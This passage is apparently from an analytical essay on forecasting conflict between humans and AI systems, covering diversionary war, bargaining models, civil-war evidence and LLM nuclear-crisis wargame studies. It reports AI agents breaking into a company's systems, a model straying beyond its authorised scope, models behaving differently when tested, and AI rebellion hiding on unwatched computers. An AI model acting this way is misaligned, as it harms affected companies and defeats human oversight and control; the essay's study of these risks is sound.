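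Levy concluded that a purely structural theory can't explain the democratic peace, since such a theory treats democracies and dictatorships alike. That conclusion is somewhat hasty, because Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa argued in 1995 that the peace appears clearly only after 1945, when most democracies had a common enemy in the Soviet Union. If they are right, shared interests explain much of the finding, and a structural theory with more than two parties could account for it.

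### Wars that serve someone at home

Leaders in trouble at home may start a war to win back support. Scholars call this diversionary war, or scapegoating. Russia's interior minister reportedly wanted "a short victorious war to stem the tide of revolution" before the war with Japan in 1904. That war, Fearon's example of an information failure, may also have had a domestic motive. Many people explain Argentina's attempt to seize the Falkland Islands in 1982 in a similar way.

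The evidence beyond such cases is mixed. Levy reports that statistical studies mostly found no relationship between conflict inside a state and its conflicts abroad, although some found a weak one after controlling for other factors such as the type of government. Most of these studies used data only from 1955 to 1960, an unusually peaceful period. By contrast, Richard Rosecrance compared periods of European history between 1740 and 1960 and found that war tended to coincide with insecurity among elites. Case studies probably exaggerate the link, because historians of war rarely write about troubled leaders who stayed at peace. Turmoil inside a state may also lead to war by tempting another state to attack it.

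The sociologist Lewis Coser added that an outside conflict unites a group only if the group already has some cohesion and its members think the enemy threatens all of them. Many later researchers neglected these conditions. In a country whose leader blamed AI systems for unemployment, the first condition might hold but not the second. People who had lost their jobs might support an attack, while companies that depended on those systems might see it as an attack on themselves. Coser's argument predicts that a war would then deepen the divisions at home, but a leader who misjudged this might start one anyway.

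Interest groups can also push a state towards war without any leader planning a diversion. Jack Snyder argued in *Myths of Empire* (1991) that states expand too far when a few powerful groups trade support for each other's programmes. In Germany before 1914, landowners wanted tariffs against Russian grain, while the navy and heavy industry wanted battleships. Both programmes were adopted, and Germany antagonised Russia and Britain at the same time, which was more dangerous than what any one group had asked for.

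A similar coalition could form against AI systems. Unions might want to remove them from workplaces, and security agencies might want to seize the computers they run on. If each supported the other's demand, the resulting government policy could leave AI systems with very little to lose. A forecaster who assumed that humans had one set of aims would miss this possibility.

### How a private gain removes the bargain

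Consider again the dispute over goods worth 1, in which A wins a war with probability p and the war destroys a share d. A as a whole expects p(1 − d) from fighting. Now suppose that A's leader also gets a private benefit g from going to war, such as a better chance of staying in office, and can't get it in any other way. The leader will accept a deal only if A's share is at least

p(1 − d) + g.

B will still concede at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), which equals p(1 − d) + d. A deal is therefore possible only if g is no larger than d. If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, B will concede up to 0.6. A leader with a private benefit of 0.25 demands 0.65, so the two sides fight.

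The condition does not contain p, so two disputes with the same balance of power could end differently because only one involves a leader who needs a war. This is the strongest argument for studying what happens inside the parties. If both leaders have private benefits from war, their sum has to stay below d for a deal to be possible. A leader who would probably lose office after a war has a negative g, which makes a deal easier.

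The benefit is measured relative to the leader's own stake in the country's share, so a benefit of 0.25 can be small in absolute terms even though it equals a quarter of everything in dispute. A dictator who would lose little personally from a national disaster needs only a small reward to make war worthwhile, whereas a leader whose career depends on the country's welfare needs a large one. Institutions matter to the forecast largely because they determine this stake.

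Private benefits also add to other causes of war. Suppose that A's leader puts A's chance of winning 0.15 higher than B does. With d at 0.2, this disagreement alone uses up 0.12 of the bargaining range and still leaves room for a deal. A private benefit of 0.1 alone would also leave room for one. Together they use up 0.22, which exceeds the range and leaves no deal. A forecaster who judged each cause separately would wrongly predict peace.

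In Jackson and Morelli's model, a leader's political bias is the leader's share of what the country would gain from a war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. A leader who owns 10 percent of the country's wealth but would take 30 percent of the spoils has a bias of 3. An unbiased leader has a bias of 1. The same ratio applies to payments received in peacetime, so the other side can sometimes buy off a biased leader.

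In their main numerical example, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War costs each of them 10, and the winner takes another 40 from the loser. An unbiased leader expects to lose 10 on average and will pay up to 10 to avoid this. A leader with a bias of 3 counts the gains three times over, so the possible spoils are worth 60 to this leader against expected losses of 30. A payment of 10 is also worth 30 to this leader, which is just enough to keep the peace. The same arithmetic gives the other results below:

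| Bias of one leader | Bias of the other | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Peace without payment |
| 2 | 1 | Peace after a payment of 5 |
| 3 | 1 | Peace after a payment of 10 |
| 4 | 1 | War |
| 3 | 3 | War |

The countries are equally strong in every row, but relative power still matters in the model because it affects how much one side will pay and how large a bias it takes to cause war. Jackson and Morelli also show that bias can be a response to the bargaining situation. Citizens may want a hawkish leader who can extract payments from a rival. If they choose one before they know how large the spoils of a war will be, they may end up in a war they had hoped only to threaten. Humans could make the same mistake by electing someone to drive a hard bargain with AI systems.

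Nobody has a direct measure of bias, which is the main weakness for forecasting. Jackson and Morelli assume that democratic leaders are less biased on average, but they accept that two democracies could fight if their leaders were biased enough. A forecaster would have to look for indirect signs, such as an approaching election, a leader's control over seized computers, or a ruling party whose donors would profit from the conflict.

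### Does Goldstein contradict himself?

Goldstein leaves internal politics out of his model, but he later warns that AI systems will displace workers and that politicians may find it convenient to start a war against AI systems as a diversion. He thinks AI systems would make especially tempting scapegoats because they are not human and would be easy to blame for economic problems. He also proposes making peace more likely by bringing AI systems into existing democracies or building a democratic AI state.

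The proposals are consistent with his model. To recommend a democratic AI state, he needs to know only that it would make war less likely than some alternative would, not that anybody will build one. It is sensible to base forecasts on what one can estimate now and to give advice about what people can still change.

The warning about scapegoats is harder to reconcile with his reasons for leaving internal politics out. One reason was that such causes have less to do with the features of the party under attack, yet his explanation of why politicians might attack AI systems relies largely on those systems' features. The other reason was that we can say little about the motives of future interest groups, but here he gives a plausible motive and names an observable condition, job losses, that would strengthen it.

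Leaving institutions out of a final forecast can also make it less accurate. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of conflict is 10 percent if AI systems have a recognised place in democratic government and 40 percent if they don't. A forecaster who has no idea which will happen may reasonably treat the two as equally likely and report 25 percent, but should revise that estimate if a government grants AI systems rights or passes a law to treat them all as property. Goldstein can therefore omit institutions from a simple model without being inconsistent. His claim that the structural level is unavoidable holds if it means that every forecast needs that level, but his own warning about scapegoats shows that a forecaster can also use information from other levels.

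### When AI systems rebel inside a state

Internal politics matters even more if the conflict is a civil war. Goldstein imagines AI systems living under human governments as slaves or with few rights, and so having a powerful incentive to rebel. He is especially worried about states with weak institutions, where successful rebels could found an AI state that later fought human ones.

In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, Fearon and Laitin (2002) argue that grievances are too common to explain where civil wars break out. Rebels usually begin with far fewer fighters than the government has, often only hundreds or a few thousand, so they survive only if they can hide. To do that, they need difficult terrain and local people who won't inform on them. A government with weak police and little local information can't find them and may attack civilians indiscriminately, which brings the rebels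 new recruits.

In a 2003 study, Fearon and Laitin compared 161 countries from 1945 to 1999, treating each country in each year as one observation. On average, the odds that a civil war would start in a given year were 41 percent higher for each $1,000 less in income per head. For an otherwise typical country, the chance of a civil war starting within a decade was 18 percent near the bottom of the income range, 11 percent in the middle and 1 percent near the top. Fearon and Laitin interpret low income mainly as a sign of a weak state, though it may also help rebels recruit. The odds were 67 percent higher after recent political instability and more than five times higher in a country's first two years of independence. Ethnic diversity made no clear difference once they accounted for income, and neither did economic inequality or discrimination against minority languages and religions.

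These results count somewhat against Goldstein's expectation that mistreatment would drive AI systems to rebel, although none of these measures captures treatment as severe as slavery. They suggest asking where rebellious AI systems could hide. Guerrillas may hide in mountains, but AI systems would need computers that nobody was watching closely. Many of those computers are in rich countries, which Fearon and Laitin found to be almost immune to civil war. Income per head may therefore be a poor guide to the risk of an AI rebellion. A government's ability to inspect data centres and notice stolen computing time might be a better guide.

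Democracy doesn't clearly help here either. Goldstein cites James Lee Ray's work to claim that the democratic peace extends to civil wars. But Fearon and Laitin found that, at the same level of income, civil wars broke out no less often in democracies than elsewhere. This doesn't refute the claim, which is about pairs of democracies, because their finding covers only the government's side and rebels are seldom democratic. It does suggest that giving AI systems the vote would be weak protection on its own, because a small group that loses every election could still rebel. Governments that mixed democratic and autocratic features had about 68 percent greater odds of civil war than full autocracies, so a half-finished reform might be the most dangerous arrangement.

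There is slightly more evidence for another of Goldstein's proposals, that other countries commit in advance to intervene against an AI revolution in a weak state. In their 2002 draft, Fearon and Laitin found fewer civil wars in France's former African colonies during the years when France was ready to defend their governments, although the estimate was uncertain. But many of the governments France protected were dictatorships, so such a policy could protect bad rulers as well as prevent rebellions.

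Weak states might also contribute to conflict by losing control of AI systems they had bought or copied. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) examine this possibility in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, which covers civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that are not wars between great powers. They ask whether these conflicts contribute much less to catastrophic risk than great-power war does, or whether the difference is less than a factor of ten. To answer this, they draw a chain of causes, break it into factors where the evidence allows, and judge whether more conflict would increase each factor. They use the probability scale of British intelligence analysts, which gives words such as "likely" a numerical range. They judge the direction of each change but not its size, and they never estimate the risk from great-power war.

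They don't attempt such a breakdown for loss of control, which they define as AI systems acting with substantial autonomy towards objectives that their operators can't reliably predict, constrain or override. They think a breakdown would give false precision, so they instead describe how a government fighting a long war might rush an unreliable system into service, then let it take over intelligence or administrative work as trained people became scarce. Foreign inspectors might not see the problem, or might have no safe way to reach the computers and shut them down.

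Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their work and a priority for further research. They point out that governments at war may prefer systems they can rely on, and that AI could strengthen a weak administration. The argument also depends on smaller powers or armed groups obtaining very capable systems. Even then, a system that its operators can't override may do harm without organising a sustained war, which limits what the argument can contribute to a forecast of large-scale conflict. The paper is most useful for showing that a human war could weaken the institutions that would otherwise stop an AI rebellion early, an effect that a model containing only humans and AI systems can't represent.

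### Who decides how fast AI grows?

The structural model takes the growth in AI's power as given. This is reasonable for most power shifts between states. Germany, for example, had no peaceful way to stop Russia from building railways. But humans build AI systems, and at least for now those systems depend on human firms for chips, electricity and training. If humanity were one decision-maker and feared the shift in power, it could slow AI development without fighting. Goldstein's own proposal to limit the growth of AI capabilities assumes that humans have this choice.

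Events in 2026 show that firms can pause their own AI development. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI also paused other training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India (September 2026). Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

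None of this shows that firms will slow down for years. A two-week pause is about 4 percent of a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026 on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many capability tests, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. That increase is roughly in line with the trend since 2024. The September pause is too recent to show up in such scores, and OpenAI intends to resume training once it is confident in its additional safeguards.

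Because of competition, a developer that would like everyone to slow down may still refuse to do so alone. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This is a bargaining problem among humans. Each developer keeps most of the revenue from a more powerful system but bears only a small part of the harm from any resulting war, much like the biased leader in Jackson and Morelli's model.

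Governments could change these incentives, but they have done little so far. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit (September 2026) described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, and the Associated Press reported that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. A few days earlier, the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios (September 2026). Talks like these might eventually produce limits that both countries could verify. According to Gizmodo, Trump named Jay Clayton on 4 October to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". It is too early to say whether this will affect the pace.

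Firms and governments partly decide how fast AI grows, and their decisions depend on rivalry between firms and between states. For forecasts of a few months, news from inside one company can matter more than the long-run trend. For forecasts of several years, the trend is probably the better starting point unless governments agree on limits they can enforce. In the two-round model, humans' later chance of winning, p<sub>2</sub>, therefore depends partly on human politics. A forecaster who estimates p<sub>2</sub> from a graph of past progress is assuming that firms and governments will keep behaving as they have.

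### What if nobody knows the AI side's institutions?

A defender of the structural view can reply that all this evidence concerns human institutions, and that nobody knows how an AI party would govern itself. Goldstein suggests that AI systems might begin with strikes, then pool money for research, vote online, pay for their own police and eventually collect taxes. They might also organise through very large AI corporations. He thinks these differences matter less than the structure of the game between the two sides.

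The reply is weaker than it looks, because learning about the human leader changes the forecast even if the forecaster knows nothing about the AI side. The bargain fails when the two leaders' private benefits from war add up to more than d. If d is 0.2 and the human leader's benefit is 0.25, the sides will fight unless whoever decides for the AI side would privately lose at least 0.05 from war.

Some guesses about the AI side are also better than others. If it consisted of identical copies that all wanted the same outcome, its decision-maker would have no separate interest, and private benefits could be close to zero. They could be larger if each copy wanted computing power for itself. An AI corporation might have managers whose rewards differed from everyone else's, and an alliance of different systems might trade favours as Snyder described. A forecaster can assign probabilities to these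 arrangements and see whether the forecast changes much. If it doesn't, ignorance about AI institutions is not a serious problem.

The objection is stronger for distant dates. Human institutions can change quickly too. Germany, for example, was a democracy in 1928 and a dictatorship by the end of 1933. Someone forecasting conflict in 2060 can say little about who will govern the major powers or own the data centres, and may do best to average over many possibilities. For 2028 or 2030, many of the relevant firms, laws and governing parties already exist, and a forecaster who ignores them loses useful information.

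## The individual-level view: model human leaders and particular AI systems

A forecaster who knew which governments and firms would face a crisis in 2030 might still need to know who would be running them. Two presidents with the same army, the same voters and the same rival could decide differently about war, and so could two AI systems in the same situation. The evidence about human leaders comes mostly from history, but researchers can run experiments on AI systems.

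### When does it matter who is in charge?

Daniel Byman and Kenneth Pollack defended the study of leaders in *Let Us Now Praise Great Men* (2001). Many political scientists had ignored individuals because they seemed too varied to support a general theory. Byman and Pollack replied that one can generalise about when individuals matter. A leader's aims and temperament matter more when power is concentrated in that person's hands, when pressures at home and abroad conflict or are hard to read, and when circumstances are changing quickly. For example, they contrasted Bismarck, who kept France isolated, with Wilhelm II, under whom Germany lost its treaty with Russia and alarmed Britain.

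In such examples, other things changed along with the leader. Germany was much stronger under Wilhelm than under Bismarck, and its neighbours might have turned against it whoever was in charge. To isolate a leader's effect, a researcher needs cases in which leaders left office by chance.

Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found something close to this in *Hit or Miss?* (2009). Many people have tried to kill national leaders, and small accidents often decide whether they succeed, so Jones and Olken compared countries where the leader was killed with countries where the leader survived an attempt. Both groups had the kind of politics that produces assassins, so those politics can't explain a difference between them. NBER's *Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008) reports that the death of an autocrat made a move towards democracy in the following year 13 percentage points more likely. The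 deaths of democratic leaders had no comparable effect on institutions, which fits Byman and Pollack's point about concentrated power.

This is good evidence that individuals can change what a country does, but it is only indirectly about war. Jones and Olken's finding on war concerns the intensity of small-scale conflicts, not whether a new war begins. An assassination may also frighten the successor or start a struggle for power, so the 13 points measure the combined effect of these and the change of leader.

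Research on leaders' backgrounds addresses war more directly. Horowitz and Stam (2012), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, studied more than 2,500 heads of state between 1875 and 2004. Some scholars had long thought that military service makes leaders more aggressive by teaching them to see force as a normal solution to political problems, while others, following Samuel Huntington, thought that soldiers are cautious because they know the harm war does. Horowitz and Stam suspected that each view fit different soldiers, since people who serve without fighting become familiar with force but never face its dangers.

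In the data, leaders who had served in the military but had not seen combat were significantly more likely to start wars and lesser military disputes than those who had fought. Former rebels were also especially likely to start disputes, perhaps because people who join a rebellion are unusually willing to take risks. Combat veterans were no more aggressive than other leaders, except where civilians had weak control over the armed forces.

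Countries in dangerous regions may both choose leaders with military backgrounds and fight more wars, which could explain the pattern. Horowitz and Stam controlled for this and also looked separately at leaders who had come to power in the most nearly random way, and the pattern remained. With Cali Ellis, they extended the work to leaders' families and occupations in *Why Leaders Fight* (2015). They concluded that who holds office plays a critical role in when and why countries go to war, within limits set by domestic institutions and the international system.

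These are averages, and individual leaders often depart from them. Cambridge Blog's *What Motivates Leaders to Go to War* (2016) mentions Kaiser Wilhelm as a leader who fits the pattern and Jimmy Carter as one who doesn't. Carter served on submarines without seeing combat, but few people thought of him as an aggressive president. The data are also limited to leaders who faced human opponents. The equivalent of service without combat might be years of relying on AI systems without seeing one fail badly, but this is a guess that no historical data could test.

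### The people who run AI firms

Byman and Pollack's three conditions seem to hold for AI today. A few companies build the most capable systems, their executives face conflicting pressures from governments and markets, and the technology is changing fast. In the pauses of 2026, a small number of people at OpenAI and Anthropic could halt work that no law required them to halt. A president with emergency powers might have only days to decide whether to seize a data centre.

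But influence over a decision doesn't show that another person would have decided differently. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes how American AI firms gave up limits on military work. In January 2024, OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses but kept a ban on developing weapons. In November, Anthropic and Meta arranged to supply their models to American defence agencies. In December, OpenAI partnered with Anduril, a weapons company, and in February 2025, Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

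Erskine and Miller emphasise how much power these companies have over the direction of AI. For a forecaster, it is at least as interesting that four firms with quite different leaders moved in the same direction within about thirteen months. This suggests they were responding to the same incentives, in which case knowing any one chief executive's character would have added little to a forecast. A better test of leaders' personal influence would be a case in which firms under similar pressure acted differently.

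The leaders who matter also change quickly. In October 2016, OpenAI was less than a year old and Anthropic did not exist, so forecasters could not have known to study the temperament of Anthropic's future chief executive. The American president in October 2036 will normally be whoever wins the 2032 election. As with institutions, knowledge of individuals is most useful for forecasts of the near future.

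### Running the same crisis again and again

Researchers can put a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to respond in text, through the same crisis a thousand times, which nobody can do with a president. If a model threatens force in 20 percent of its answers to a question, an estimate from a hundred runs will usually be within 8 percentage points of that rate, and an estimate from ten thousand runs will usually be within 1 point. More runs reduce the error from chance, but they don't help if the question is unlike a real crisis.

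In an early study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models lead invented nations in wargames. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Those models are now old. The study showed that models might be dangerous advisers in a crisis, but it did not determine which features of a crisis drove their choices.

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, that it led a nuclear-armed power and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 whether it would order an intervention. He used five scenarios, including a preemptive war and a humanitarian intervention. In each, he varied seven facts, such as the chance of victory and the expected number of deaths. Each fact had two versions, giving 128 combinations per scenario and 640 in all. He ran each combination 100 times, for 64,000 answers.

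The average score was about 35. High domestic support raised it by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23. Heavy military losses, civilian deaths, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered it by 6 to 9 points. These four factors lowered the score more when domestic support was high, probably because low support had already pushed it near its minimum.

At the individual level, GPT-4o-mini's choice depended mostly on one structural cause, the likelihood of victory, and one national cause, public opinion. A forecaster who knew only that the model responds to these two causes would have predicted its choice fairly well. The seven facts and the scenario together explained 77 percent of the variation in its scores.

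Chupilkin then tried four other models on one scenario, in which a great power considers invading a country that left its sphere of influence three decades ago and now wants closer ties with a rival alliance. He describes the results as "remarkably consistent", but his own figures give a different impression:

| Model | Average score | Effect of likely victory | Effect of high domestic support | Effect of a closing window |
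|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7 | +24.9 | +26.4 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 2.1 | +1.6 | +1.0 | +1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 3.0 | 26.5 | +3.9 | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 39.1 | −7.7 | +18.7 | +19.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.6 | +9.4 | +13.5 | +1.8 |

GPT-4o almost never favored invading, whatever the facts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 favored it less when victory was likely, an odd result that makes Chupilkin wonder whether the model had trouble with the scenario. The last column shows the effect of a "closing window", which means that the chance to attack will soon be gone. This is close to the fear of decline behind preventive wars. A closing window hardly affected four of the models but raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's score by 19 points. If leaders differ this much in how they respond to one, a structural forecast of preventive war also has to take into account who the leader is.

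The experiment is an importantly limited test of the bargaining model because the AI model was asked only whether to invade and had no deal it could accept instead.

### Do the players matter more than the game?

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave models a longer and more complicated crisis. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players judged the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action. The actions ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 for his analysis, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

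The three models played very differently. In games without a deadline, Claude won all six of its games against the other models, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games. In games with a deadline, Claude won only two of six, and GPT-5.2 won six of eight. The median of GPT-5.2's highest action in each game rose from 175, a nuclear alert, without a deadline to 900, beyond a threat of all-out nuclear attack, with one. Claude's median was near 850 in both kinds of game.

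Payne concludes that "Actor Characteristics Trump Structural Incentives", which challenges the structural view. His main example is a scenario about the credibility of an alliance, run from the same opening conditions with only the players changed. When Claude played against Gemini, the scenario became a nuclear crisis that ended after 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, the game lasted the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear alerts, although one was slowly losing territory.

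This evidence is interesting, but there are reasons not to accept so strong a conclusion. The comparison involves very few games, a limitation Payne acknowledges for the study as a whole. A deadline also gives a losing player an incentive to gamble, because waiting on turn 14 is worthless if the player will lose for good on turn 15. A structural forecaster would therefore have predicted GPT-5.2's behavior, but would find Claude's steadiness harder to explain. Payne also did not run the same scenario with and without a deadline, so he can't separate the effect of the deadlines from that of other details in the scenarios.

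The rules of the game matter too. On each turn, the player who escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, even when they were losing. Payne finds this alarming, but the rules gave them little reason to concede. All the games about a rising power contained arguments for acting before the balance shifted. But the instructions had told the models that the opportunity might not come again, so these arguments are weak evidence for the theory of preventive war.

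After one side took an action at the nuclear level, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time, which bears on whether humans could deter an AI opponent. No humans played the games, so we can't tell from them how often humans would have backed down in the same position.

### How stable are the answers?

The largest of these studies used short questions instead of games. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, then varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

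In the scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 differed by more than chance would explain. No pair differed clearly on whether a country should acquire nuclear weapons, because almost every answer was no.

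A model's behaviour on one topic was a poor guide to its behaviour on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in a crisis and never recommended using nuclear weapons, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. A forecaster who judged it dovish from the escalation test would have overestimated its cooperation on arms control.

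The models also answered the same prompts inconsistently. All five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. In 24 percent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A model could still have a stable tendency to threaten nuclear force one time in five, for example, even if nobody can predict which time it will be. But the inconsistency limits how well anyone can forecast a single decision.

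The country being advised made an even larger difference than the choice of model. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, a gap of 21 points, compared with 15 points between the most and least forceful models. Jensen and colleagues warn that this gap is not necessarily bias, since countries do have different nuclear doctrines and the models often referred to them. For a forecaster, it means that a model's choices depend heavily on which country it is advising, so the individual and country levels both matter in these data and the individual level does not dominate.

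In Jensen and colleagues' study, every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers about escalation, whereas at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of Payne's games. Part of the gap arises because the first figure counts single answers and the second counts whole games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 choices between them. If each choice carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include at least one use. A small risk per decision can therefore become a large risk over a long crisis. But 47 percent is only about half of Payne's figure, and it is a high estimate because every model was below 2 percent. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the setting, including rules that rewarded escalation.

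GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' questions, but in Payne's games it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time without a deadline and every time with one. A change of model can't explain this difference, and a forecaster who had only one of these results would have a badly incomplete picture of the system.

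Smaller changes can also matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models each made one decision after nine fixed rounds of a crisis, and only the language varied. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Several models also refused to answer when asked directly about launching a strike, but they all took part when the researchers presented it as a move in an academic game. It is unclear whether the refusal or the move better predicts what the model would do in a real crisis.

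*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models on a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more after instructions that emphasised coercion, though the paper counted economic pressure and hostile rhetoric as escalation, as well as military moves. The Chinese models behaved differently from the Western ones. Jensen and colleagues decline to draw that distinction from their own results, because two Chinese models were the most forceful in their tests and another was the least.

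### Is a simulated choice a real disposition?

Erskine and Miller raise the more basic objection that language models only appear to deliberate and exercise judgement. The models predict which words are likely to come next, and people who mistake the result for judgement will trust it too much. If they are right, it may seem wrong to treat a model's answers in a wargame as evidence of its motives.

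For forecasting, though, a disposition need only be a stable tendency to act in a certain way under given conditions. An automatic system that reliably fires on approaching aircraft has one, and we can predict what it will do without crediting it with judgement. Likewise, a model's tendency to imitate a Cold War general matters to a forecast if it could lead the model to order a real attack.

The objection is stronger when applied to whether the imitation would carry over to different conditions. A model trained on a great deal of writing about the Cold War may repeat familiar moves in a game about two nuclear powers, but its training data contains no history of wars between humans and AI systems. Payne defends his historical setting by pointing out that the three models behaved very differently in it, so the setting alone did not dictate their choices. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't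 show that the same differences would appear in a conflict over an off-switch.

In all these studies, the model leads or advises a human state against another human state, with aims that the researchers largely supplied. Forecasters of conflict between humans and AI need to know what an AI system would do on its own behalf if humans tried to shut it down or limit its growth. A model might readily threaten a rival in the role of Premier Beta and still accept shutdown without resistance, or the reverse. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in a real crisis.

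The format can also hide behaviour that matters for bargaining. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with an extra option, "None of the above". In arms control, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which the original choice between cooperating and refusing could not have shown. Payne's finding that models never make concessions may partly reflect a similar lack of options, since his game let players give something up but not trade it for something in return.

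Evidence from real use can help with some of these problems. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face. Such incidents are too few and varied to give reliable rates, but if a model looked restrained in simulations and its copies then broke into real networks, a forecaster should trust the simulations less.

### Can measurement answer Goldstein?

Goldstein leaves motives out of his model because he thinks we know too little about them. A defender of the individual level can reply that we can know more about the motives of AI systems than about those of future presidents. Developers shape an AI system's motives during training and can test how it behaves in many simulated crises before release, which nobody can do with a presidential candidate.

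The claim about design is the weaker part of this reply. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, but he acknowledges that he can't prove this from outside OpenAI. Even if he is right, the model stopped showing restraint when it faced a deadline and defeat, so the training would have raised the threshold for extreme action without ruling it out. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, is a clearer example of design going wrong, since the company presumably did not intend to build a model that strayed outside its authorised scope.

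That example also supports the other half of the reply, because OpenAI's tests detected the problem before release. A developer's favourable claims about its own model deserve more caution than an unfavourable result that delays a product. Outsiders can seldom repeat the company's internal tests, and it gains from a reputation for safety but has much less reason to invent a fault.

Measurement is most useful where it supplies an input that the structural model needs but can't provide, such as bias in judging an opponent. This bias can produce an information failure that an outsider could predict. Payne compared each model's predictions with what its opponents did. On average, GPT-5.2 expected its opponents to be 43 points less aggressive on his scale than they were, while Gemini expected them to be 55 points more aggressive. Claude's bias was only 6 points because its errors in the two directions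 nearly cancelled out, but its individual predictions missed by 85 points on average. If these tendencies carried over to real disputes, a forecaster could expect GPT-5.2 to be caught unprepared more often, and Gemini to see threats that weren't there.

Forecasts at this level also depend on whether a party keeps its word, which is central to commitment problems. Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middling levels it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. Human negotiators who had tested it only on minor matters would have trusted it when they shouldn't have. Tests at higher stakes might let them identify a model that does keep agreements and reach a bargain that would otherwise fail. However, the agreement would stay reliable only if the next version of the model inherited the same disposition.

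The rapid replacement of models is most damaging to forecasts at the individual level. Payne published his results in February 2026, and by September OpenAI had a new leading model, GPT-6 Astra. Payne sees some continuity between generations. In an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner, he and Baptiste Alloui-Cros found that OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even when others exploited them. That resembles GPT-5.2's behaviour in games without deadlines. But OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o within months of each other, and Chupilkin's scores for them were 33 and 2. Knowing which company developed a model is evidently not enough to predict its disposition.

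Three versions of Claude Sonnet behaved differently in these studies. Version 3.5 was the most willing to invade of the five models in Chupilkin's comparison. Version 4 threatened all-out nuclear attack, or came close to it, in 64 percent of Payne's games. Version 4.5 was among the least forceful in the study by Jensen and colleagues. Anthropic may have made its models more restrained, or the differences may come entirely from the tests. Finding out would require running all three versions through the same crises.

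Jensen and colleagues have published their scenarios, prompts and answers, so researchers can repeat the tests on each new model. Results from successive models would show whether dispositions change gradually, change abruptly or stay roughly constant between versions. If they stay roughly constant, tests of current systems would be useful for forecasting several years ahead. If they change abruptly, each result would be useful only while that model is deployed, though it could matter a great deal then if many copies were making decisions at once.

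## Whether there would be two sides at all

Tests of a single model are more informative if thousands of copies share its disposition. Whether they would is part of the larger question of who would be fighting whom, which matters for all three views. If either the AIs or the humans don't form a single party, forecasters at every level have to change what they model.

### One AI party against humanity

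The simplest answer is that AI systems would act together as one party. Goldstein considers the objection that they couldn't do this without a government of their own. He replies that they might form a government, and that they could also fight without one.

In his view, AI systems need only enough collective decision-making to build power comparable to a human state's. They could use cyberattacks to punish AI systems that refuse to cooperate. The steps he imagines, from strikes to taxes, require increasing cooperation. A strike might need only the AI workers at one company, while research that improves every AI system's abilities needs help from systems that could benefit without contributing. An AI police force might start by protecting ordinary systems from rogue humans and rogue AI agents, then grow until it could fight off a small state.

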